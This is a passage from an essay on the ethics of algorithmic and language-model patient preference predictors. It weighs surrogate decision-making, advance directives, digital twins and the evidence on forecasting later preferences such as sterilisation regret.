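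The population-based predictor is likely to fail for people whose views are unusual for their background. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised one. They would fine-tune a large language model on text by or about S, which means training it further so that its output reflects that text. The text might include her medical records, emails, social media posts and answers to questionnaires. If there were too little of it, her relatives could answer questions about her. Developers could train the model more times on her medical records than on, say, her shopping history.

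The personalised predictor would estimate which treatment S would want and how sure she would be. It would also estimate how she would want others to decide for her, such as how much say her family should have. Unless S had left instructions, relatives with legal authority would decide what part it played. Ideally, she would have said in advance which data it could use and how much weight its predictions should have against her relatives' views.

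When Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they had not yet finished their own prototype. They report that another team had tested a similar predictor, built with different machine-learning methods, and that it did at least about as well as relatives typically do.

Both proposals leave people in charge, at least at first. Hubbard and Greenblum, whom Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper cites, argue instead that algorithms should replace relatives as decision-makers if the algorithms are more accurate and less biased. They come closest to claiming that accuracy confers authority. If relatives decide for S only because they are the best judges of what she would want, a more accurate algorithm would have a better claim to decide. But relatives may also decide because she trusted them to, or because someone must answer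 for the decision, and accuracy would not give an algorithm either of those grounds.

### Whether patients want it to prevail

In a survey about the population-based predictor, nearly 80% of patients wanted others to use it if it would make their relatives' judgements more accurate, but they differed about how it should be used.

| What patients wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Their family should receive the prediction | 54% |
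| Doctors should follow it unless the family objects | 18% |
| Doctors should follow it even if the family objects | 7% |
| Nobody should use it | 15% |

Only about one patient in fourteen wanted the predictor to prevail over relatives. But most people don't want their family to decide however badly it guesses. According to Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement once they knew that relatives often don't know what the patient wants. Perhaps few wanted the predictor to prevail because many want their relatives to check the prediction and step in if it seems badly wrong.

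The survey asked people to assume that the predictor would improve accuracy, and it did not cover models trained on private messages. Such models are more personal, which might make them either more or less popular. Earp and colleagues (2026) discuss a study which found that German anaesthesiologists and internists were generally reluctant to use such tools. The doctors worried that nobody could explain the predictions and that patients would lose their individuality, though they also thought the tools might save time and reduce bias.

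### Evidence about similar people

Critics of the population-based predictor compare it to a puzzle about legal evidence. A blue bus kills a man, and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone, because the figure is unrelated to how carefully the company trains its drivers or maintains its brakes. Critics likewise think it is disrespectful to infer S's wishes from the choices of other young married women.

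A related objection is that an algorithm may rely on facts the patient would reject as reasons. An elderly, devout Catholic might think her faith matters greatly to a decision about life support and her age does not matter at all, yet the algorithm may use both.

Defenders reply that a predictor treats a patient's age as evidence, not as a reason. Being born in the American Midwest might help predict that someone will refuse aggressive treatment, even if it doesn't cause the refusal and nobody thinks it is a good reason to refuse. Suppose you would win a million dollars on a game show if your spouse could guess which treatments you would want. You would probably want your spouse to use your birthplace if it helped.

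They also point out that a court starts by presuming that the company is not liable, so the evidence has to be good enough to overturn that presumption. When S's doctors consult a predictor, they don't know what she wanted or which treatment is better for her. They have no presumption to overturn, so it seems reasonable to use whatever evidence there is. This is a good reply in S's case, but it depends on there being no decision by anyone that the prediction would displace.

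It is less clear what to do if a patient objected to the method in advance. Suppose a woman, now unconscious, had asked others not to consider her birthplace when deciding for her, but using it would raise the chance of predicting her choice correctly from 55% to 75%. Defenders of predictors accept that her request matters but deny that it is a matter of autonomy, which they think concerns what happens in her life and not what her surrogate was thinking. This seems to dismiss the autonomy objection too quickly, because her request is the only decision in the case that she actually made.

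### Understanding the patient and imitating her

Personalised predictors avoid some of these objections because they use S's own words. But other critics think that respecting her autonomy requires a model of how she thinks, including how her beliefs, wishes and fears fit together, and not just a record of her preferences. Starke and Jox, quoted by Earp and colleagues (2026), say that applying a patient's personal reasoning takes "rich relational and narrative experience of the person".

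Earp and colleagues reply that we do not require relatives to understand a patient's reasons. A granddaughter may remember that her grandfather wanted no treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, without knowing why. Her memory is still useful. But if he had said nothing about comas, she would need some idea of his reasons to work out what he would have wanted, and so would a model. Understanding matters mainly because it helps with new cases. If a model could handle new cases well without it, this objection would be much weaker.

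Writers also disagree about what the model should predict. In Enoch's example, a patient might refuse treatment only because she fears needles. Earp and colleagues accept a suggestion from another critic, Schwan, that the model should predict what fits the patient's deeper values rather than what she would actually say.

This is sensible for a patient who can't speak, but it makes "accuracy" harder to define. Researchers can check a predicted choice against what a competent person actually chooses. To check a prediction about that person's deeper values, they must first decide which choices express those values and which come from fear or weakness of will. If S's parents thought her wish to stop treatment was despair and her husband thought it was a conviction, a more accurate model of what she would say would not settle their argument.

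A model's fluency can also hide its errors. Starke and Jox warn that a fine-tuned model may fall back on the views most common in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite view. Its answer might still sound like her. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem because developers can adjust how strongly the patient's text affects the model. They want to build such a model and test it. Testing could show how often the model is wrong across many patients, but S's husband still would not know whether the sentence on the screen came from something she had written or from what strangers tend to write.

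### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns this worry into a dilemma for the personalised patient preference predictor (P4). If a patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, her doctors and family should read it, so the predictor is unnecessary. If the records contain no such evidence, the predictor can only fall back on patterns in other people's writing, so it is unhelpful and may mislead, because it will still produce an answer.

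Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. Suppose that a month earlier, during a long and serious conversation about the right to die, she messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A predictor might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the message, because they could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking.

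Suppose Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that condemned withdrawing life support, and she often condemned it too. Recently she told a friend that she had begun to doubt this view, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to reproduce the view that appears most often, which may no longer be hers. Giving some sources extra weight would not reliably help, because both views appear in recent private messages.

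Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a "retriever", which would search Alice's records for relevant statements. It would show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. Her family and doctors would interpret the statements, but they might also read things she never meant them to see, such as evidence of an affair. Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

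The dilemma may be too simple, because evidence can be useful without being obvious. Alice might have made hundreds of small choices that together suggest how she weighs independence against survival, even if no single message would tell her family much. Earp and colleagues hope that a model could detect such a pattern, which a short list of quotations could not show. But her family would struggle to tell a real pattern from an invented one, because there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to particular messages.

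Earp and colleagues (2026) suggest that a predictor could give reasons for its answer. It might cite a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Relatives could check that the email existed and decide how much it mattered. They would then be relying on the email, much as Marchegiani recommends. However, the citation would not prove that the predictor had based its answer on the email.

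Sharadin also objects that there would be many reasonable ways to build a predictor. Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper describes five versions that use different information. One trained on S's emails might favour continuing treatment while one trained on questionnaires favours stopping. Sharadin asks how doctors could choose between them in a principled way. If each version were right equally often across a large group of patients, accuracy would give doctors no reason to prefer one, and whoever chose the version would be choosing S's treatment.

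### Advice that is hard to refuse

Supporters of both predictors usually describe them as advice. Critics doubt that doctors and families could easily disregard it, especially if regulators had certified the software. A doctor who went against a prediction and turned out to be wrong would have to explain why, whereas one who followed it could blame the software.

Relatives might feel the same pressure. If the predictor's numerical estimate supported S's parents, her husband would have to dispute it as well as their view. Earp and colleagues (2026) reply that doctors already expect relatives to give evidence for what they say, and that disagreement with the prediction might reveal that a relative was really thinking about money or his own grief. They add that families could choose not to use the predictor, and that hospitals should make clear that people remain responsible for the decision.

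Families would be better protected if they could refuse before anyone saw a result. Once the doctor has read that S would probably want to stop treatment, her husband can decline to look at the prediction, but he can't make the doctor forget it. The rule must also specify who makes the choice, because letting "the family" decide does not help if her parents want to use the predictor and her husband does not.

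It would also help for a predictor to show how uncertain its predictions are, as Earp and colleagues (2024) recommend, because language models can sound equally confident whether or not they have good evidence. A figure of 55% would at least give S's family a reason not to treat the prediction as her answer, but a figure of 95% might make the prediction even harder to resist. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, among the critics Earp and colleagues respond to, argue that a tool used to challenge relatives or settle their disputes must be demonstrably more accurate than they are.

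That is a good minimum requirement for S's case, since a tool that guesses no better than her husband should not be used to correct him. Meeting it would justify considering the tool's prediction but would not show that the prediction should settle the decision.

### A decision and a correct prediction

Funer and Hempeler argue that an advance directive respects a patient's autonomy better than even a very accurate prediction. One of their reasons is that a directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient formed and expressed, while a prediction is an inference about what she would probably prefer.

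This reason depends on how good the evidence is. Directives can be vague or out of date, and a predictor that drew on a patient's messages from last month might be a better guide to what she would choose today than a form she signed fifteen years ago. If evidence were all that mattered, a good enough predictor could outrank a directive.

Their other reason holds however good the evidence is. They quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's remark that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Signing a directive is making a decision, much as signing a will disposes of property and does not merely indicate who the owner would like to have it. If a lawyer could predict with 99% accuracy whom a client would name as her heir, the client would still not have made a will.

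Suppose S had signed a directive refusing artificial nutrition in a persistent vegetative state, and a very accurate model gave a 90% chance that she would now choose to continue it. On Funer and Hempeler's view, her doctors should follow the directive. They might look for evidence that she had changed her mind while still competent, and the model's output could be a reason to look. But if they found none, the output would not revoke the directive.

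The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Marco Annoni, another critic, holds that respecting a patient's autonomy requires a specific act of self-determination by her, not just correctly identifying her preferences. Earp and his colleagues agree that autonomy is more than getting what one would have wanted. They place decisions on a spectrum, with a competent patient's own choice at the top, and claim only that when no such choice is available, following her inferred values respects her more than ignoring them. That seems right. If S never signed anything, Funer and Hempeler's argument gives her doctors no reason to prefer a coin toss to a prediction, and Funer and Hempeler accept that a predictor could be useful.

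The remaining disagreement is partly a practical one about where to put effort. Funer and Hempeler want developers to use AI to help people write directives. Earp and colleagues (2026) answer that campaigns to promote advance planning have had limited success for decades, and they cite a literature review that found no evidence that such planning made patients more likely to receive the care they wanted.

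Two other commentators, Ballantyne and Style, have suggested a use that might satisfy both sides. While a person is still competent, a predictor could draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve. However accurate the draft was, it would have no authority until she adopted it. After that it would be her decision, even if the prediction was wrong. Its authority would be doubtful, though, if she had approved it without reading it.

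### From S to Ana

A model that predicted Ana's opinion at 40 would have a very different job from one that predicted what S would choose.

| | S | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | What she would choose now if she could | What she will think at 40 about a choice made at 28 |
| What happens without the model | Others have to guess | Ana decides |
| What the person has said | Things she wrote before losing capacity | A present request, and nothing from the age of 40 |

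Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, distinguish two easily confused questions. The counterfactual question is what a future adult would decide if she could travel back to the present. The endorsement question is whether she will be glad or sorry about what was done. Ana at 40 might regret the operation, yet she might choose it again if she could return to 28 with the hopes and worries she had then. Evidence about later regret bears mostly on the endorsement question, but substituted judgment requires an answer to a counterfactual question.

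Ana also doesn't need anyone to decide for her. The main argument for using a predictor for S is that somebody must decide for her and may otherwise guess badly, so the predictor only has to improve on her relatives' guesses. Nobody has to guess what Ana wants, so evidence that a model predicts better than her mother or her doctor would not show that it should override Ana.

The reply to the blue-bus objection fails in Ana's case for the same reason. It worked for S because the evidence did not have to overcome a presumption. Here it does, because doctors presume that a competent patient's decision about her own body stands. Using a prediction to refuse her is like using the 99% figure to convict the bus company, and the figure in her case is only 20%.

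Marchegiani's dilemma is harder to escape in Ana's case than in Alice's. Alice's messages might contain her view of life support, but Ana's messages at 28 cannot record what she will think at 40. They may show that she is sentimental about babies or has changed her mind about other things. To predict her opinion at 40 from this, the model has to rely on how the opinions of people like her have changed, so its most important step is statistical however much of her personal data it uses.

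Some of the same researchers have begun to design models for competent people. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* describes a system that would combine a model of someone's psychology with a model of her circumstances, then simulate how she might respond to different outcomes. It would draw on evidence about how similar people expected to react and how they actually did. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest testing such systems first on lower-stakes matters, such as reactions to exam results, and warn against treating the systems' predictions as authoritative.

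One argument for predictors still applies in Ana's case. A birthplace or a shopping history can be good evidence even if nobody regards it as a reason, so Ana has no general ground for dismissing a forecast because of where it came from. A model might well predict how women like her feel at 40 better than she can. This supports showing her the forecast, but it gives nobody else a reason to act on it against her will. The worry about advice that is hard to refuse is also a reason to let her decide whether her surgeon sees the forecast.

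The standard view of adult patients, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe it, agrees with Feinberg's. Doctors should respect a competent adult's decision, at least when she is refusing treatment, even if they knew "with 100% certainty" that she would later regret it. Some philosophers dispute this, and Ana is requesting surgery rather than refusing it.

Wilkinson and colleagues are more sympathetic to using predicted later preferences for children, though not as substituted judgment. Their example is Hannah Jones, an English girl who refused a heart transplant at about 12. Nobody forced her to have it, but she later changed her mind, had the operation, and at 18 said she was glad. If a child cannot yet decide for herself, a forecast that she will be grateful for treatment can help to show that it is in her best interests. But others already have to judge what is best for such a child, and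 the forecast is one thing they consider. Ana is 28, so nobody has the job of making that judgment for her.

### Authorising a predictor in advance

Suppose S had signed a statement, while competent, asking doctors to follow a particular predictor if she ever lost capacity, even if her husband disagreed. Her statement would give the predictor much of the authority that accuracy cannot. People are already allowed to appoint someone to decide for them without knowing what that person will choose, and S would have chosen a predictor in a similar way. The 7% of patients who wanted a predictor to prevail over their family could sign such a statement, and the 15% who did not want a predictor could sign one forbidding its use.

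Her statement would need to be more specific than "follow the algorithm". Different versions may give different answers, so she would have to say which one to use, as well as what data it could have and what should happen if its prediction was uncertain. She would also need honest information about how often it was wrong. If she had agreed because a company exaggerated the predictor's accuracy, her permission would be as doubtful as consent to an operation whose risks the surgeon had hidden. Accuracy therefore still matters, because she relied on it when she gave the predictor its role.

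Her relatives could authorise its use if she had said nothing, but their permission would carry less weight, because they would be deciding how to guess on her behalf. Earp and colleagues (2024) list other possibilities, such as using only public information about her or not using a predictor at all, and do not choose between them.

S authorises the predictor, which is supposed to predict S's own wishes. If Ana authorised a model to veto her operation, that would be a voluntary veto, with the problems of any precommitment, and the woman of 40 would have played no part in it. She could not have chosen the model, checked its data or dismissed it for misrepresenting her. If she turned out to be content without children, she would have no way to tell the hospital that it had refused Ana because of wishes she did not have.

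## How well later preferences can be predicted

Ana's gynaecologist can tell her that the model gives a 20% chance of regret, but most published accuracy figures are little help in judging whether to believe it. Researchers usually check forecasts against what people say the same day or a few weeks later. To test a forecast like Ana's, they would have to record it, wait years and then ask the same person. A few studies come close, but nobody seems to have done this for an irreversible choice the person had made.

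### People about themselves

Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their tenure decision. The professors expected that being denied tenure would make them much less happy for about five years. But academics who had been denied tenure within the previous five years were not significantly less happy than those who had received it.

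Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that studies like this exaggerate the error. People tend to forecast how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general. When Levine and colleagues asked about the event both times, the forecasts were accurate. Ana might therefore predict quite well how sorry she would be at 40 about the operation, but still overestimate how much her regret would spoil her life.

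Another common mistake is projection bias, which means assuming that one's later tastes will be closer to one's present tastes than they turn out to be. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave it a simple form in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003):

predicted later value = (1 − α) × actual later value + α × present value

Here α runs from 0, for a perfect forecaster, to 1, for someone who expects no change at all. They cite an experiment in which office workers chose a snack to eat a week later, at a time of day when they would be hungry. Of those who were hungry when choosing, 78% picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. In the figures used earlier for Pettigrew's formula, Ana values not having the operation at 2, and her regretful later self values it at 9. If α is 0.5, Ana will predict 5.5, a change in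 the right direction but half the actual size.

People may also underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported.

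One objection is that the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked the personality results against a panel that had measured the same people about a decade apart, but their evidence on values and tastes relies more on memory. Another objection is that someone who expects to change but does not know in which direction may sensibly give her present tastes as her best guess. Ana could say that she doesn't expect to want children and still accept a one-in-five chance that she will.

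The best-known gap between forecast and experience concerns disability. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), and 54.3% of those with serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent, which is far better than most outsiders expect. For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their mood several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were about the same, though the healthy people had predicted that patients would be much less happy. The patients, for their part, overestimated how happy they would have been if they had never fallen ill.

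However, Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in German and British panels from before they became disabled, and found that their life satisfaction fell and mostly did not recover. Mood also differs from preference, since a dialysis patient can be as cheerful as a healthy neighbour and still badly want working kidneys. So these studies give Margo reason to doubt her gloomiest expectations when she writes her directive, but they do not show what she will want.

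### How long treatment preferences last

If people often change their minds about treatment, a method that accurately predicts what they want now may not predict what they will want later. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies that had asked the same patients more than once. In 17 of 24 studies, more than 70% of patients gave the same answer each time. Seriously ill patients' preferences were generally more stable than those of older people in better health. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* summarises the review as finding that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably. The typical rate of change may be lower, because in most of the studies more than 70% of patients kept the same preferences.

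People's answers can change even within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. When they saw the same pair again, they changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers also trained a model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, and in three of four tests the error rate rose as the training data got older. If a model of someone's choices can go out of date in two weeks, a model of Ana at 28 may be badly out of date when she is 40.

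### Relatives about patients

Researchers usually test how well relatives can predict a patient's preferences by describing a situation to the patient, asking which treatments she would want, and separately asking a relative to guess her answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

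Other writers sometimes misstate the result. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes 68% as a level that relatives rarely exceed, but it is an average. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no better than chance, which would be 50% on a yes-or-no question.

A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives similar figures for scenarios in which the patient has dementia or another cognitive impairment. Among the studies that measured simple agreement, the median was 71%. The middle half of the results fell between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%.

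It is unclear whether discussing patients' preferences helps relatives predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no overall benefit from earlier discussions. But in a 1994 study of 50 pairs, which the dementia review includes, accuracy was 29% higher among pairs who had discussed the patient's preferences. In another study, relatives predicted more accurately after listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher.

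In all these studies, researchers ask both people at about the same time, so the results measure how well a relative knows the patient's present views about an imagined future. Suppose a daughter has a 68% chance of correctly guessing her mother's present answer to a yes-or-no question, and her mother has a 25% chance of giving the opposite answer two years later. The daughter's guess will match the later answer if she was right and her mother didn't switch, or if she was wrong and her mother did. If the accuracy of the guess and the mother's switching are independent, the chance of a match is 0.68 × 0.75 + 0.32 × 0.25, or 59%.

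Nobody can directly check a prediction of what a patient like S wants, because she can't say what she wants while she is unconscious. Ana will be able to say at 40 whether the model was right, but that will be too late to help her decide.

### Algorithms about patients

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues describe the first working preference predictor based on machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running survey of older Europeans and tried to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more detail about the person's own preferences.

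They trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating until everyone had been in the test group. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. For one question, this supports the claim that an algorithm can guess at least as well as a spouse. But 70.6% is only slightly better than the 68% average for relatives in the older studies, which used different scenarios.

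A figure like 70.6% is also hard to judge without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. If 60% did, a rule that always guessed "yes" would be right 60% of the time.

Some participants' answers may also have rested on a mistake. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, studied older Swiss adults from the same survey and found that those who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers will predict preferences that rest on the same mistake, so it could correctly predict what a man would say today but not what he would say after a frank talk with his doctor.

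Like the studies of relatives, this one compared predictions with what people said in the survey. It did not predict what they would say years later.

### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses information about a person to answer questions as that person would. The tests measure accuracy in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

In the largest test, detailed personal data brought little benefit. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then asked 1,784 of these people and their twins the same new questions across 19 new studies. Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

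| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Full twins and twins that knew only demographic facts did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in accuracy. The correlation measures how well the twins reproduced which people scored higher than others on a question. Full twins were clearly better at this, but their correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people.

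Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results for 500 members of a long-running German panel. Their most accurate twins scored 78.8%, and their highest correlation was 0.590. This may be because their test questions came from the same survey as the models' information, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. A model that had only messages Ana wrote at 28 would be predicting something even further from the information it was given.

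Some researchers report a digital twin's accuracy as a share of how consistently people repeat their own answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives 71.7% as the average accuracy of an earlier set of twins. People matched their own earlier answers with about 82% accuracy after two weeks, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Judging a twelve-year forecast in the same way would require knowing how consistent people are over twelve years.

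Scores are lower when only an exact match counts. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that giving the model only the parts of each person's survey history relevant to a question, instead of the whole history, raised exact matches from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of testing and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

A digital twin can have a low average error and still model individuals poorly. If most people score near 3 on a five-point personality scale, a twin that always answers 3 will usually be close. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this pattern in personality questionnaires, where many models gave answers close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. Ana is in a minority for her age, so a twin that favours typical answers will tend to predict that she will want children,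 whatever she has written.

### Forecasts of later answers and events

The closest thing to a test of forecasting later answers comes from a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's answers from before 2023 and had the models predict the same people's later answers. On the panel's core questions, which cover subjects such as health, family and values, the best version matched 53.6% of answers exactly, compared with 47.8% for a model given no information about the person.

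The gain is real but small, and most of it came from background facts such as age and household. With those facts alone, the same model matched 51.5%. The three language models tested differed little from one another, so a stronger model might not help much. Accuracy was highest when most people gave the same answer and lowest for people whose answers were unusual.

Even this study is not quite the test Ana needs. It mixed people who had changed their minds with people who hadn't, and did not measure whether the models predicted the changes. A model could do well by predicting that no one would change their mind.

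Researchers have forecast events somewhat further ahead. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) organised a competition, described in *Births are difficult to predict*, in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey of about 1,400 people's health, values and plans, and some later used official records on about six million people.

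The best survey model picked out 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it picked out had one. Its F1 score, which is twice the product of these two rates divided by their sum, was 0.76. The best model using official records scored 0.59, though the two scores are not strictly comparable because births were more common in the survey sample.

People's stated intentions about having children were the most useful predictor of whether they would have a child in the next three years. A simple model that used only these intentions scored 0.64, and most of the competitors' survey models did no better. When the organisers removed the intentions from two of the models, both performed much worse.

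Chance also limits how well births can be predicted. Couples who are trying to conceive can succeed in the first month or the thirtieth, and contraception sometimes fails. Sivak and colleagues estimated that this randomness alone would keep even an ideal model of the survey data to a score between 0.86 and 0.94.

Doctors also try to use models to predict what patients will report after treatment, such as their pain or quality of life. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of these models, found that they performed poorly to moderately. The most important predictor was often what the patient had reported before treatment.

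These results make it harder to use a forecast against Ana. Her statements are probably among the best evidence a model could have about her future, and she says she does not want children. To predict that she will change her mind, the model has to give more weight to weaker evidence, such as her age. That weighting may still be right, because three years is much shorter than twelve and intentions may lose their predictive value over time.

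### What women report after sterilisation

Studies of sterilised women do cover the years that matter to Ana, and can show how often women like her come to regret the operation, but they differ in what they count as regret. A woman might be sad that she can't have a child, want the operation reversed, or think she made the wrong choice, and any of these can be true without the others.

*Poststerilization regret* (1999) reports the main long-term study, which covered women sterilised in the United States between 1978 and 1987. It is the source of McQueen's regret figures of 20.3% for women sterilised at 30 or younger and 6.3% (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 9.4%) for those among them who had never given birth. The figure for older women was 5.9%. Among the younger women, it was 22.3% for those sterilised within a year of their youngest child's birth and 8.3% for those whose youngest child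 was at least eight.

The interviewers asked whether sterilisation had been a good choice, so "regret" here is closest to a judgement that the choice was wrong. The 20.3% is also cumulative and would include a woman who expressed regret at 33 but was content at 40, so the share who regretted the operation at any one time was probably lower.

*Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), an early report from the same study, found regret in 2.0% of women after one year and 2.7% after two. By five years the figure was 7.0%, according to *Women's Regret After Sterilization Procedures* (Walling, 2002). A hospital that checked a new model's forecasts after two years would therefore miss much of the regret it was trying to predict.

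*Requesting information about and obtaining reversal after tubal sterilization* (Schmidt, 2000) reports that over 14 years, 14.3% of women in the same study asked for information about reversal, but only 1.1% had one. Among women who were 18 to 24 at the operation, 40.4% asked. Asking doesn't prove regret, and some women who regret the operation may not have a reversal because it is expensive and often fails.

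More recent figures come from a national survey that interviews each woman once. In *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, Danvers and Evans (2022) found that 12.6% of women sterilized between the ages of 21 and 30 had undergone a reversal or definitely wanted one, compared with 6.7% of those sterilized later. *Age and Risk of Sterilization Regret* (2022), a commentary on their paper, notes that regret rose until women were about 35 and then fell until 45, and contrasts this with the older study, in which regret increased over time. But the older study's figure is cumulative and so cannot fall, which means the two patterns may be compatible.

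The 21.3% that made Ana's score plausible comes from the same national survey, reported in *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026). That figure includes women who "probably" wanted a reversal, and only 13.5% definitely wanted one.

| What researchers counted | Which women | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ever said it had not been a good choice, over 14 years | Aged 30 or younger at the operation, 1978–87 | 20.3% |
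| The same | Aged 30 or younger and had never given birth | 6.3% |
| Asked about reversal, over 14 years | All ages, 1978–87 | 14.3% |
| Had a reversal, over 14 years | All ages, 1978–87 | 1.1% |
| Definitely wanted a reversal or had one | Aged 21–30 at the operation, interviewed 2015–19 | 12.6% |
| Definitely or probably wanted a reversal | All ages, interviewed 2022–23 | 21.3% |

Chiang and colleagues also contradicted the older study's finding on women without children. In the 2006–2019 data, childless women's odds of wanting a reversal were about nine times those of women with one or two children. But childless women made up less than 1% of the sterilised women in the sample, about thirty people, and some may have had the operation for medical reasons rather than because they wanted no children. The older study's estimate for childless women is also imprecise. So researchers don't know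 whether having no children makes Ana much less or much more likely to regret the operation.

Later preferences are hard to predict partly because regret can depend on events nobody can foresee. *Sterilization, Infecundity, and Reproductive Autonomy in Rural, Suburban, and Urban America* cites research linking the wish for a sterilization reversal to the end of one relationship and the start of another. Even a model with complete information about Ana at 28 could not predict whom she will meet at 36.

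### Whether patients come to approve of involuntary treatment

Psychiatrists sometimes expect patients to be grateful later for treatment they resisted. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 62.6% of 1,353 patients in ten European countries approved of their involuntary admission when asked three months later. Approval was 57.7% among patients whom staff had medicated by force and about 65% among the rest.

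The researchers could not interview another third of the patients. The approval rate would have been about 42% if all of them had disapproved and about 75% if all had approved. Both assumptions are extreme, but patients who are angry about their treatment may well be less willing to talk to researchers.

How many patients later approve of their admission also depends heavily on the study and the question asked. *Coercion in psychiatric care* describes a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later thought their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of South African patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that someone had admitted them. A forecast that a patient will see the need for treatment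 is therefore a poor guide to whether he will be glad of it. Neither attitude shows that he will give up his complaint, as Chwang's theory of subsequent consent requires.

Many patients also have mixed views. *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare* reviewed 291 interview-based studies, of which 279 reported at least one negative experience and 167 at least one positive one. These are counts of studies, so they do not show how common either view is among patients, but they make it hard to believe that gratitude is the normal response.

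A psychiatrist who predicted that every patient would approve would have been wrong for 37% of those interviewed in the European study. This gives Marit another reason to write a self-binding directive, because her doctors would then know that she herself had approved of such treatment while she was well, and would not have to rely on what most patients say afterwards.

### Calibration and the individual

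Even if a model's 20% is correct on average, it may provide little information about Ana. Suppose 1,000 women have the operation and 200 come to regret it. One model gives every woman a score of 20%. Another gives a score of 5% to 500 women, 25 of whom regret it, and a score of 35% to the other 500, 175 of whom regret it. Both models are perfectly calibrated, because at each score the share of women who regret the operation equals the score, but only the second distinguishes women at higher risk of regret from women at lower risk.

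Simple accuracy does not show this difference. If the scores were turned into yes-or-no predictions, both models would predict "no regret" for every woman, since no score is above 50%. Both would be 80% accurate, and neither would identify any of the 200 women who regret the operation. The Brier score is a better measure. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting regret as 1 and no regret as 0, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.16 and the second about 0.14.

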